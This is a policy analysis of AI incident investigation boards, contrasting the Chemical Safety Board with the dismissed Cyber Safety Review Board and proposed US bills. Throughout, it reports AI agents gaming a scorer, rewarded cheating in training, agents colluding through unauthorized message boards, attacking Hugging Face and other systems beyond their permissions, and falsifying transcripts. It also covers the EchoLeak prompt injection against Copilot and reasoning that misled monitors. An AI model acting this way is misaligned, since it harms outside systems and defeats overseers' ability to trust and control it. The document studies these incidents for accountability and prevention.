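The best defense of the voluntary approach is that Microsoft cooperated. Subpoenas probably wouldn't have solved the main mystery, because Microsoft could not hand over logs it didn't have. But the board relied heavily on what Microsoft told it in meetings, while the CSB could take the control data from Texas City and calculate the liquid levels itself. Microsoft also had unusually strong reasons to help, since the government was both a major customer and a victim. Its cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how the next company would behave, and Greene himself now recommends a limited power to compel evidence.

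### Dismissed in the middle of a case

In late 2024 the board began a fourth review, into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into US telephone networks. CISA was still helping companies remove the hackers, and some companies worried that it would pass what they told it to the board. Greene, then at CISA, spent weeks assuring them that it would not. He found that companies were more comfortable sharing embarrassing information with the FBI and the NSA, and he thinks the board's closeness to CISA was perhaps the biggest mistake in its design.

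The review ended when President Trump took office in January 2025. In a memo, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and immediately ended all memberships on several advisory committees, according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Because the memo covered other committees too, it is weak evidence that the administration objected to the board's findings.

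Trump did not cancel Biden's executive order, so the board still formally exists. Hanson reports that DHS had appointed no new members by November 2026. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, had asked DHS to review the board's structure before reviving it, because he saw no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest.

Over six days that November, failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA disrupted services. Officials blamed none of them on hackers. Rosenzweig (2026) argued in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that the public was left with "self-serving explanations" from the organizations involved. The old board might not have helped, since it had never reviewed an accidental outage. In September and November 2026, members of Congress proposed successors that would also cover AI.

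### Why one board survived

The Trump administration tried to get rid of both boards in 2025, which makes the comparison unusually direct.

| | CSB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order |
| Members | Up to five, whom the Senate confirms | About 15 officials and outside experts with other jobs |
| Removing members | Only for cause, under the statute | DHS dismissed them all by memo |
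| Staff | About 40 | Five |
| Money | Its own budget from Congress | Support from DHS |
| Evidence | Can compel it | Voluntary |
| Who picks cases | The board | The president or DHS leaders |
| Federal agencies' duty to reply | EPA and Labor Department, within 180 days | None |

The CSB's legal basis and separate budget probably mattered most, because they gave its defenders months to lobby Congress, while DHS could dismiss all the cyber board's members in a day. The Salt Typhoon review was over by the time four Democratic senators wrote to protest.

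The board's membership made things worse, because many of the officials on it, including Silvers, would have left with the Biden administration anyway. The board also had only five staff, so few people could have continued the investigation while it waited for new members, as the CSB's investigators can.

The cyber board also had less time than the CSB to win supporters. It had published three reports, while the CSB had been publishing them for more than 20 years. The technology industry's support for the board was conditional. The board's lack of subpoena power is a less convincing explanation for its dismissal, because a board that could compel evidence would have been just as easy to dismiss.

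A statute would have helped only if Congress had written it carefully. The DHS bill would have required the department to have a board, but it let the secretary appoint the members and placed no limit on dismissing them. A new secretary could still have replaced every member in the middle of an investigation.

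## Could a board find the root causes of an AI incident?

The Cyber Safety Review Board never learned how hackers got Microsoft's key, because Microsoft had no logs that could settle the question. An AI incident board would depend on company records even more. Almost all the evidence of an AI incident consists of computer files, and the developer has usually decided in advance which ones to keep. After an explosion, by contrast, investigators can collect broken valves and chemical samples whether or not the plant's owner prepared for an investigation.

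### Evidence that investigators can run again

Computer files have one big advantage over wreckage, which is that an investigator can rerun them. The CSB's engineers could test the surviving twin of the Clairton valve, but they could not burst the original again. If a developer has saved the version of the model that caused an incident, an investigator can give it the same task hundreds of times, change one condition and count how often it misbehaves.

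| Evidence from an AI incident | Closest equivalent at a chemical plant | Can investigators rerun it? | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model version | The valve that burst | Yes, if the developer gives them access | The developer deletes it or locks it away |
| Prompts and instructions | Written procedures | Yes, with or without changes | Nobody records which version was in use |
| Logs of the agent's reasoning and actions | Data from the control system | No, but they can study each step | Routine deletion, crashes or tampering |
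| Records from tools and websites | Gauges and alarms | Only while the tools and sites stay the same | Other companies hold many of them |
| Company decisions | Emails, budgets and interviews | No | People forget, or never write anything down |

Investigators can copy everything in the table except people's memories.

OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Its technical report on the incident describes how it then measured how often models attack the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when a model ran with the instructions and software that customers get in ChatGPT. The CSB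 rarely has such a direct comparison. But OpenAI did not name the model it tested, so a board would want to repeat the experiment.

Some incidents are hard to rerun. Websites change, and in July about 1,200 agents were influencing one another, so restarting one of them would not reproduce what happened. The model may also be unavailable. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so outside investigators could not run it. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it ruled out the most informative experiments.

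Developers also delete records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that Anthropic kept users' inputs and its models' outputs for 30 days by default, and had agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. An investigation may need much older records. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during security tests. In August it found one from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If Anthropic had deleted those transcripts after 30 days, the evidence of the January case would have been gone months before the search.

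### Knowing what happened but not why

Even with a complete log, investigators may be unable to explain why a model acted as it did. An engineer can explain the Clairton fracture by comparing the pressure in the valve with the strength of cast iron. But a language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted automatically, and nobody can yet reliably trace a particular decision back through them.

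Investigators therefore rely heavily on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. It can be very revealing. For example, OpenAI's models have written about cheating on a test before doing it. But as Ezell and colleagues point out, the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action.

A model's chain of thought can also mislead the reader. When Anthropic studied its own incidents, an AI monitor flagged 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50 percent when it could not, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. The model's justifications had apparently made bad actions look reasonable. An investigator could guard against this by judging the actions before reading the explanations.

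Anthropic's incidents also raise the question of what counts as the cause. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security, along with Claude's motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. Anthropic's later assessment identified biased reasoning as a recurring problem across the incidents. The mistaken connection and the model's behavior were both necessary, so a CSB logic tree would join them with an "and." A board would still have to decide whether to direct its main recommendation to the people who configure the tests or the people who train the model.

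Even the developer may not know which part of training caused an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter users excessively. OpenAI had complete access to the model and its own records, but it could only hypothesize that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, had caused the problem in combination.

### A framework for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues adapted a framework for organizing such an investigation from methods for studying human error, including one that aviation investigators use. Their framework divides the causes into three groups.

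| Group | What it includes | Main records needed |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software around the model | Training documents, a log of changes, and records from each software component |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | User prompts, the pages and files the agent read, and each tool's version, permissions and errors |
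| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice | The agent's reasoning, outputs and actions, with times |

The framework uses "cognitive" to describe visible mistakes and does not assume that an agent thinks like a person. The three groups form a causal chain, in which the cognitive error is closest to the harm and the other two groups help explain that error.

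Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. An outsider can tell from public information that Copilot's filters missed the malicious email and that Copilot had access to the inbox. The outsider can't tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These failures need different repairs. To tell them apart, investigators would need the email, Copilot's reasoning and its output. They would also need Microsoft's record of changes to judge whether the repair was adequate.

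The framework covers management less thoroughly than the aviation method, which also classifies poor supervision and organizational pressure. The framework's system factors mostly concern how the developer trained and built the agent. An investigator who followed the framework closely might learn which training method contributed to an accident without asking why managers had ignored a warning about that method.

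In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) fill part of this gap. They want developers to record who approved a system, what risks they accepted and how employees could escalate a concern. But they found no standard requirements for monitoring AI systems or reporting incidents, no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses, and no common scale for rating how serious an incident is.

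Automated monitoring does not solve the problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. They also warn that when several agents work together, their memory systems may not let an investigator trace how one agent influenced another.

Definitions also often leave it unclear when an incident begins and ends. This strongly affected the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI chose the dates.

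### Six days of evidence

Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. OpenAI had requested the last question.

The investigators originally planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they described gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whereas the CSB held 370 interviews about Texas City.

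To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that they had slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. This was a good test because it did not rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were complete, although OpenAI also supplied the messages.

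No team could have read all of this in six days. Many transcripts were several million tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes). Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 30 working years to read them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from the company, an amount equal to about 3 percent of the CSB's annual budget. The AI readers made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

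GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of assistant because about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of it. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis, but they could not rule it out. A public board could reduce this risk by giving the same transcripts to models from different developers and having people examine where the models disagree.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence by deliberately adding false entries to at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more skillful alteration would have been harder to detect. At Texas City, a supervisor had signed off on alarm checks that nobody finished, but the CSB was investigating a tower that could not alter its own readings.

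Despite these problems, the investigators reconstructed a detailed account. On July 8, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate began leaving messages for one another. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed but tried to get a passing score anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the attack resulted largely from a false belief about how OpenAI would grade the agents.

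OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions to their tasks. Both motives appeared in the agents' reasoning, but Wijk and colleagues found that learning about the scorer was the most common motive. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions more carefully would do little to stop agents whose main aim is to deceive the scorer.

The transcripts did not explain everything. Early on July 12, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at almost the same moment. The investigators suspected that something external had shut them down but could not say what. OpenAI's server records might well contain the answer, so this gap is probably due to limited access rather than the difficulty of understanding how AI models work.

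### From the attack to the company's decisions

The CSB would have looked past the agents' false belief and traced the causes upward, as it did at Texas City. The agreement between OpenAI and the investigators did not cover most of the upper levels.

| Level | What is known | Did the outside inquiry examine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate event | About 700 agents took part in attacking Hugging Face | Yes |
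| Agents' reasoning | Most wanted to learn how to fool a scorer | Yes |
| Tasks and surroundings | Many tasks were impossible, and agents could work for days and contact one another | Yes |
| Training | Earlier training had sometimes rewarded similar behavior | No |
| Response to warnings | OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble from late May | No |
| Management | OpenAI has not fully explained why it kept testing after the warnings | No |
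| Public oversight | California did not require OpenAI to report the attack | No |

The evidence on tasks is strong. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22 percent. Yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

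Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Agents tend to work longer on hard tasks, so it is difficult to separate the effects of difficulty and time in the original data. An experiment could separate them by giving some agents impossible tasks with little time and others solvable tasks with plenty of time.

The published evidence on training comes only from OpenAI. The company used AI to review the reasoning from past training runs and found examples of agents earning rewards for cheating. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found the original, copied it and received full credit. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly pried into systems outside their task. Unauthorized messages between agents stayed about as common overall, but the more serious kinds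 became much more common.

This makes training a plausible root cause, because rewarding a behavior usually makes it more frequent. But a trend within a training run doesn't prove that the rewarded cheating led to the attack, since the model was learning many other things at the same time. A better test would be to train a second model without those rewards and give it the same tasks. That could be very expensive for a large model, and only the developer would have everything needed to do it.

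OpenAI's chronology of the warnings is the closest thing to the evidence that the CSB collected about BP's management:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A security alert led responders to agents taking ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.
- **July 4 and 5:** The agents' activity made an internal service fail. Responders found that the agents had taken control of it, shut it down and made repairs. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realize that the agents had a message board or why it mattered.
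- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents set up another message board the next day.
- **July 19:** A new alert started the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, which had announced the break-in three days earlier.

OpenAI concedes that it could have acted sooner on some of these early signals. The admission is credible because it goes against the company's interest, but it explains very little. The CSB would have asked what the on-call staff knew on June 27, what rule they applied and whether anyone would have criticized them for stopping an expensive test. It would also have asked who approved the restart on July 7 and what that person had heard about the message board.

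The chronology also weakens OpenAI's description of the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events." The attack on Hugging Face may have been rare, but several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May, before the attack.

The outside investigators could not follow this up because OpenAI had limited their inquiry to June 26 through July 13. Those dates left out the first message boards, the training that may have encouraged them and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Some of the earlier messages were missing too. OpenAI told the investigators that its repairs on July 6 had erased them, but it wrote in its technical report that it had preserved the storage of the system it shut down. Both statements could be true if the replacement started empty and a copy of the old system survives.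 A board with subpoena power could demand to see any surviving copy.

The highest level is public oversight. Sidhu and colleagues explain that under California's frontier AI law, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's internal problems in May and June involved no such harm. The LessWrong post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's failures only because the agents happened to attack another company. That is probably right about the details, and it suggests that a board limited to incidents that cause serious harm would miss many warnings it could learn from.

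### Working with the company under investigation

Any AI board would need the developer's engineers to explain the systems they built. The NTSB has the same need with aircraft, and meets it through its party system. It invites organizations with relevant expertise, such as the aircraft's manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, to help with an investigation. Their specialists examine wreckage and interpret data under the direction of NTSB staff. The organizations may propose conclusions, but they don't write the NTSB's analysis or vote on its findings, and they may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them.

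The system gives a small agency access to people who know every part of an aircraft. It also relies on companies to volunteer evidence that could hurt them. On July 17, 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators traced the explosion to vapor in the center fuel tank and needed to know how the tank had become so hot. Boeing, a party to the investigation, had done a study in 1980 of overheating in the center tank of a military version of the 747, but it did not give the study to the NTSB until 1999. By then the NTSB had flown a leased 747 to measure the temperatures itself.

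The NTSB did not know to ask for the study, whether Boeing hid it or failed to connect its military and civilian work. A subpoena is of limited use when investigators don't know that a document exists. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a developer to hand over everything relevant without a specific request, with penalties for leaving something out. Another agency would have to impose the penalties if the board had no enforcement power.

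An AI board could also invite organizations with their own records, and Hugging Face would have been an obvious party in July. When OpenAI contacted it about stolen credentials on July 20, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation and found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Neither company had to rely on the other's account of the connection. Investigators would have no such check on an incident that never left OpenAI's computers, and would have to depend much more on interviews with employees.

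In the July inquiry, OpenAI had more control than a party to an NTSB investigation. It chose the dates, supplied the data, and limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had more than 100. It also removed some information about how the main model was trained and used, which an outside reader would need to judge whether training was a root cause.

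Other agreements have differed widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared about two weeks later, omitted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted it to avoid helping other developers.

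For its own security incidents, Anthropic has offered METR at least eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews in which employees may share confidential information. These terms are much better suited to finding root causes than OpenAI's, but they still depend on what a company is willing to offer. A board with the CSB's powers could set the scope itself and decide which secrets to leave out of its report. It would have to leave some out, because details of a training method or an unfixed security flaw could help competitors or attackers. Readers might then have to take part of its reasoning on trust.

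### Which causes are within reach?

With good logs and legal access to them, a board could already establish what the agents did in most incidents of this kind. It could also identify many causes in the task, the tools and the instructions by changing each one and running the model again. This would give it an advantage over the CSB, which can't repeat a refinery explosion with the trailers farther away.

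A board could also establish management failures, which would require the least new science. Investigators could use alerts, approvals, messages and interviews to explain why OpenAI let the June test continue, much as investigators used work orders and budgets to explain why BP postponed repairs. They would need the power to question managers more than a better understanding of neural networks.

The role of training is harder to establish. A board could find out which behaviors a developer had rewarded and whether they became more common, and it could sometimes test the link on a smaller model. It usually could not prove that a particular set of rewards had caused a large model to attack another company. With present methods, it also could not establish what happened inside the model when an agent recognized that the attack was wrong and joined it anyway. The chain of thought is useful evidence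 about that, but it doesn't necessarily show the cause.

Boards can often make good recommendations without this last kind of answer. The NTSB never determined with certainty what ignited the vapor in TWA 800's fuel tank. It pressed for tanks that were less likely to contain explosive vapor, and in 2008 the Federal Aviation Administration issued a rule to reduce the danger. An AI board could similarly recommend removing impossible tasks, isolating agents more securely and stopping a test if an agent escapes. But a fuel tank can explode in only a few ways, while a model with an unexplained tendency to break rules might break them in a situation that none of those precautions covers.

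## What powers would the proposed AI incident boards have?

To find out why OpenAI kept testing its agents after the June alert, a public investigator would need rights that no federal safety agency has over AI companies. Members of Congress proposed two boards that might have these rights, one in September 2026 and one in November. Neither proposal is law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

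### Senator Markey's bill

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first bill on September 24, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently hacked into outside systems, and Markey complained that the public was learning what had happened "piecemeal."

The board would closely resemble the CSB. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the president would appoint five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. No more than three could belong to one party, a limit that the NTSB has and the CSB does not. This would stop a president from filling the board with allies, but it wouldn't require a president to nominate anyone.

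The proposed board could subpoena witnesses, and its staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. It would be much stronger than the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no subpoena power and only five full-time staff.

Its main job would be to review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It could also examine three related subjects:

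- near misses, meaning unauthorized hacks by agents that somebody "narrowly averted"
- weaknesses that run through the AI supply chain
- gaps in federal regulation

The last of these would let the board criticize the government, as the CSB criticized OSHA over Texas City.

The limits on the board's main job would exclude many incidents. If an AI agent deleted a hospital's patient records during a routine task, the case would be excluded because the deletion was not a hack, even though the hospital would count as critical infrastructure. Even the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify. The federal government's list of critical infrastructure includes information technology, so the board could claim the case, but OpenAI could argue that a website for sharing AI models is not critical. Transocean similarly argued that a drilling rig was not a "stationary source," and the dispute lasted about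 four years before Transocean lost.

Under the bill, the board would work separately from regulators and "without assigning legal fault or liability." It would also coordinate with the secretary of commerce, which may mean little more than sharing information. But several other AI bills would give the Commerce Department power to police AI companies, and if one passed, the board might have to investigate the department it was coordinating with. Congress took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department to avoid this problem.

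### The November bill and a faster alternative

The second proposal was bipartisan. DiMolfetta (2026) reported it in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* on November 18, after that month's run of technology outages. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the federal government's AI agents and closer coordination between technology providers and CISA.

Since officials blamed none of those outages on hackers, a board designed in response to them would presumably cover accidents as well as attacks, which would be an advantage over Markey's. But the term "review board" could describe either a permanent agency with subpoena power or another panel of volunteers like the one DHS dismissed in 2025.

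Where the board sits in government can also affect whether companies share information. Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of the security company CrowdStrike and a former member of the cyber board, said in April 2025 that some telephone companies had refused to give CISA details of the Salt Typhoon hack because the board was part of CISA. GovExec (2025) reported that he thought a new board would need subpoena power. A subpoena would get the board its evidence, but it wouldn't make companies more willing to talk to CISA during an attack, so a new board should probably be outside CISA.

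A third design prioritizes setting the board up quickly. In July 2026, Sen. Warner's office (2026) published the text of a bill for an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, which the secretary of commerce would have to establish within 90 days. The CSB opened more than seven years after Congress created it. The commerce secretary, the head of the Commerce Department's standards institute and the director of CISA would each choose "one or more" of the AI board's members.

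This arrangement would make the board less independent, which is why a Senate committee refused to let agency heads choose most of the CSB's members. Warner's board would "address artificial intelligence risks," a broader and vaguer job than investigating accidents, so the arrangement may be reasonable for that purpose, though it would be a poor choice for an investigator.

A president could set up a board even faster by executive order. But as ProPublica pointed out in its account of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a president can't give a board subpoena power or money that Congress hasn't provided.

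### Setting Markey's board beside the CSB

In this table, "none reported" means that Johnson's account of the bill describes no such provision, which doesn't rule one out.

| | CSB | Markey's board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Act of Congress |
| Appointment | President and Senate, five-year terms | The same, with a limit of three members from one party |
| Subpoena | Yes, for testimony and evidence | Yes, for witnesses |
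| Access to the site or system | May enter the site and test equipment after a serious release | None reported |
| Duty to preserve evidence | Mostly by agreement with the company | None reported |
| Duty to answer recommendations | EPA and the Labor Department, within 180 days | None reported |
| Funding | Congress decides every year | None reported |
| Protection of witnesses | Findings barred from damages suits, and a ban on retaliation, but no immunity | The board itself assigns no fault |

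The most serious gap is the lack of a right to rerun the model involved in an incident, which an AI board would need. A subpoena for a witness doesn't provide that right, and a subpoena for documents might produce only logs. Congress could require the developer to run the board's experiments on its own computers, under the board's supervision, to avoid copying a dangerous model. The law should also specify who pays for the computing, so that a public investigator doesn't have to accept free credits from the company it is investigating, as METR and Redwood Research did.

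Preserving evidence matters almost as much, and another bill would require it. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which is mainly meant to ensure that developers can shut their systems down. The bill would also require developers to report incidents and keep forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

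An order to preserve evidence from the day an investigation opens would often come too late. Anthropic found a January incident in August, so a useful rule would have to make developers keep some records for many months, even when no one suspects a problem. Keeping these logs puts users' privacy at risk because they contain private conversations. Sidhu and colleagues point out that researchers have found ways to identify people even when companies remove names or combine records. A reasonable compromise might be to keep complete logs from a developer's own tests, which involve few customers, and to keep customers' records for a shorter time.

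The duty to reply would also need a new design, because AI has no equivalent of EPA or OSHA that could reply. Congress could instead require developers to respond to each recommendation by a fixed date, either accepting it or explaining why not. This would cost little and be much less controversial than making the recommendations binding.

Problems with funding and appointments could hold up Markey's board, as they have the CSB. The president has repeatedly tried to close the CSB. If Congress passed the bill in 2027 and he nominated nobody, the new board would exist in law but have no members. Letting members stay until their successors arrive would protect a working board, but it wouldn't help here because there would be nobody to stay.

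The promise not to assign fault binds only the board. The law would also need to ban retaliation against witnesses and limit the use of the board's findings, both in damages suits and in cases like California's against OpenAI.

Existing law may be enough to punish the break-ins, because breaking into computers is already illegal, but no existing law gives anyone the job of finding out why they happened and publishing the answer. Better enforcement therefore wouldn't replace a board. Some legislators still doubt that Congress needs to do much. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that at a House hearing on December 2, Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing the laws it already had, while Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and write new rules. White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing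 cyber incidents*, also found members suggesting that current law might be enough.

### How would a board hear about an incident?

An AI board could start by searching public reports, as the CSB did before it had a reporting rule. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches reputable media for reports of harm. These sources are useful for harms that people notice, but much less useful for incidents inside a developer's own computers, which people outside the company may not know about.

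A board would therefore depend on laws that make developers report. Three such laws exist, and a House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would add a fourth. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions in the three existing laws.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents," mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
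| New York's RAISE Act | The same | A state office | 72 hours | No, it starts in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "Serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems | National authorities | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Due to apply from August 2026, but see below |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous behavior and security failures, whether or not they cause harm | US secretary of commerce | 7 days | No, it is only a bill |

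SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and losing control of a model, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage.

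The fourth kind, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk," and it doesn't count during an evaluation designed to provoke it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool a scorer, which could count as this kind of deception. The exception for evaluations may not apply to them, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception. The catastrophic risk requirement is the bigger obstacle, and the developer makes the first judgment about whether an incident meets it.

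New York first planned a separate test, based on at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but then amended the act to use California's definition. This makes compliance easier for companies, but incidents that California's definition doesn't cover will go unreported in New York too.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers harm to health, property, the environment and fundamental rights, as well as the disruption of critical infrastructure, but not near misses. It applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for those systems. As long as those rules are on hold, Article 73 has little practical effect. Article 55 matters more for frontier developers. Since August 2025 it has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious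 incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay," but it sets no fixed deadline.

The AI Incident Reporting Act has the broadest list of what developers would have to report. According to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, an announcement from the sponsor's office, the list includes models that try to evade oversight or resist being shut down, thefts of model weights, and evidence that a model can on its own speed up the development of more powerful AI. It also includes capabilities that could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or attack critical infrastructure. For the most serious cases, the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to tell leaders in Congress.

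The bill would penalize developers who fail to report incidents and protect those who do. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* explains that a developer could owe up to $2 million for each violation, and each further day would count as a separate violation. But no one could use material against a developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case if the developer had created it only to prepare its report. This protection is stronger than any in the CSB's rules and resembles the leniency that aviation regulators show pilots who report their own mistakes. It would not cover the original logs, so a prosecutor could still use them to prove what happened.

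Commerce would have 180 days to write rules that define which models and developers the law covers. The CSB took 30 years to write its reporting rule, so it would be safer to put a basic definition in the law itself and let Commerce refine it later.

Another weakness of the bill is that it might keep incident reports from a board. Commerce would keep the reports confidential. It could share them with other agencies to stop a threat, but an investigation meant to prevent the next incident might not count as stopping a threat. If Congress creates a board, it should require that the board receive a copy of every report.

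The board might then receive more reports than it could handle. California says that OpenAI alone told it of more than 80 losses of control, while the CSB gets about 100 reports a year from the whole country. An AI board would need a short form for minor events and a rule for counting them, since one flaw in a model can cause the same failure in thousands of places. Sidhu and colleagues say it is still unsettled whether repeated failures count as one incident or many.

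### The breach of an Australian portal

In June 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's social services. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company did not notify him until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general government email inbox. OpenAI confirmed the breach publicly on September 23, the day before Markey introduced his bill.

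The breach went undiscovered for at least a month and perhaps three. The email came 10 to 40 days after the discovery, depending on when in August OpenAI found out.

No law in force clearly required a report within a fixed time. There is no sign that the breach killed or injured anyone, so it was not a loss of control in California's sense. An intrusion into a statistics portal also doesn't look like serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and it took place outside the EU.

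The AI Incident Reporting Act might have covered the breach, but descriptions of the bill differ. PolicyRisk's summary includes capabilities that enable cyberattacks, while Moran's office mentions attacks on critical infrastructure. If the breach did qualify, OpenAI would have missed the seven-day deadline even if it had learned of the breach on August 31 and told Commerce the same day it told Australia. It would have been 3 to 33 days late, and the maximum penalty for a single violation would have been $6 million to $66 million.

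That might have shortened the second delay, but it would not have shortened the first. The seven days would begin when a developer knows of an incident or reasonably believes one has happened, so a company that rarely checks its logs can stay within the law for months. A strict deadline could even discourage checking. A law would therefore also have to require developers to monitor their agents and to search old records after a related incident, as Anthropic did.

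The Australians would not have learned anything from a report to Commerce either, unless Commerce passed it on. The owner of a hacked system needs to know quickly in order to repair it and find out what the intruders took. The CSB's rule doesn't need to require that victims be notified, because people near a plant usually notice an explosion. An AI law should require a developer to notify the victim as well as the government, and to reach someone responsible for security.

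Markey's board might not have been able to investigate the breach. The portal belonged to a foreign government, so it was not a federal information system and probably not the kind of critical infrastructure Congress had in mind. The clause on near misses covers only averted hacks, and this one succeeded. The board could perhaps have studied the breach as a sign of wider weaknesses in the AI supply chain. A simpler solution would be to define the board's cases by the developer as well as the victim, so that it could investigate any serious intrusion by an AI system that an American company was running.

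### Investigation by contract

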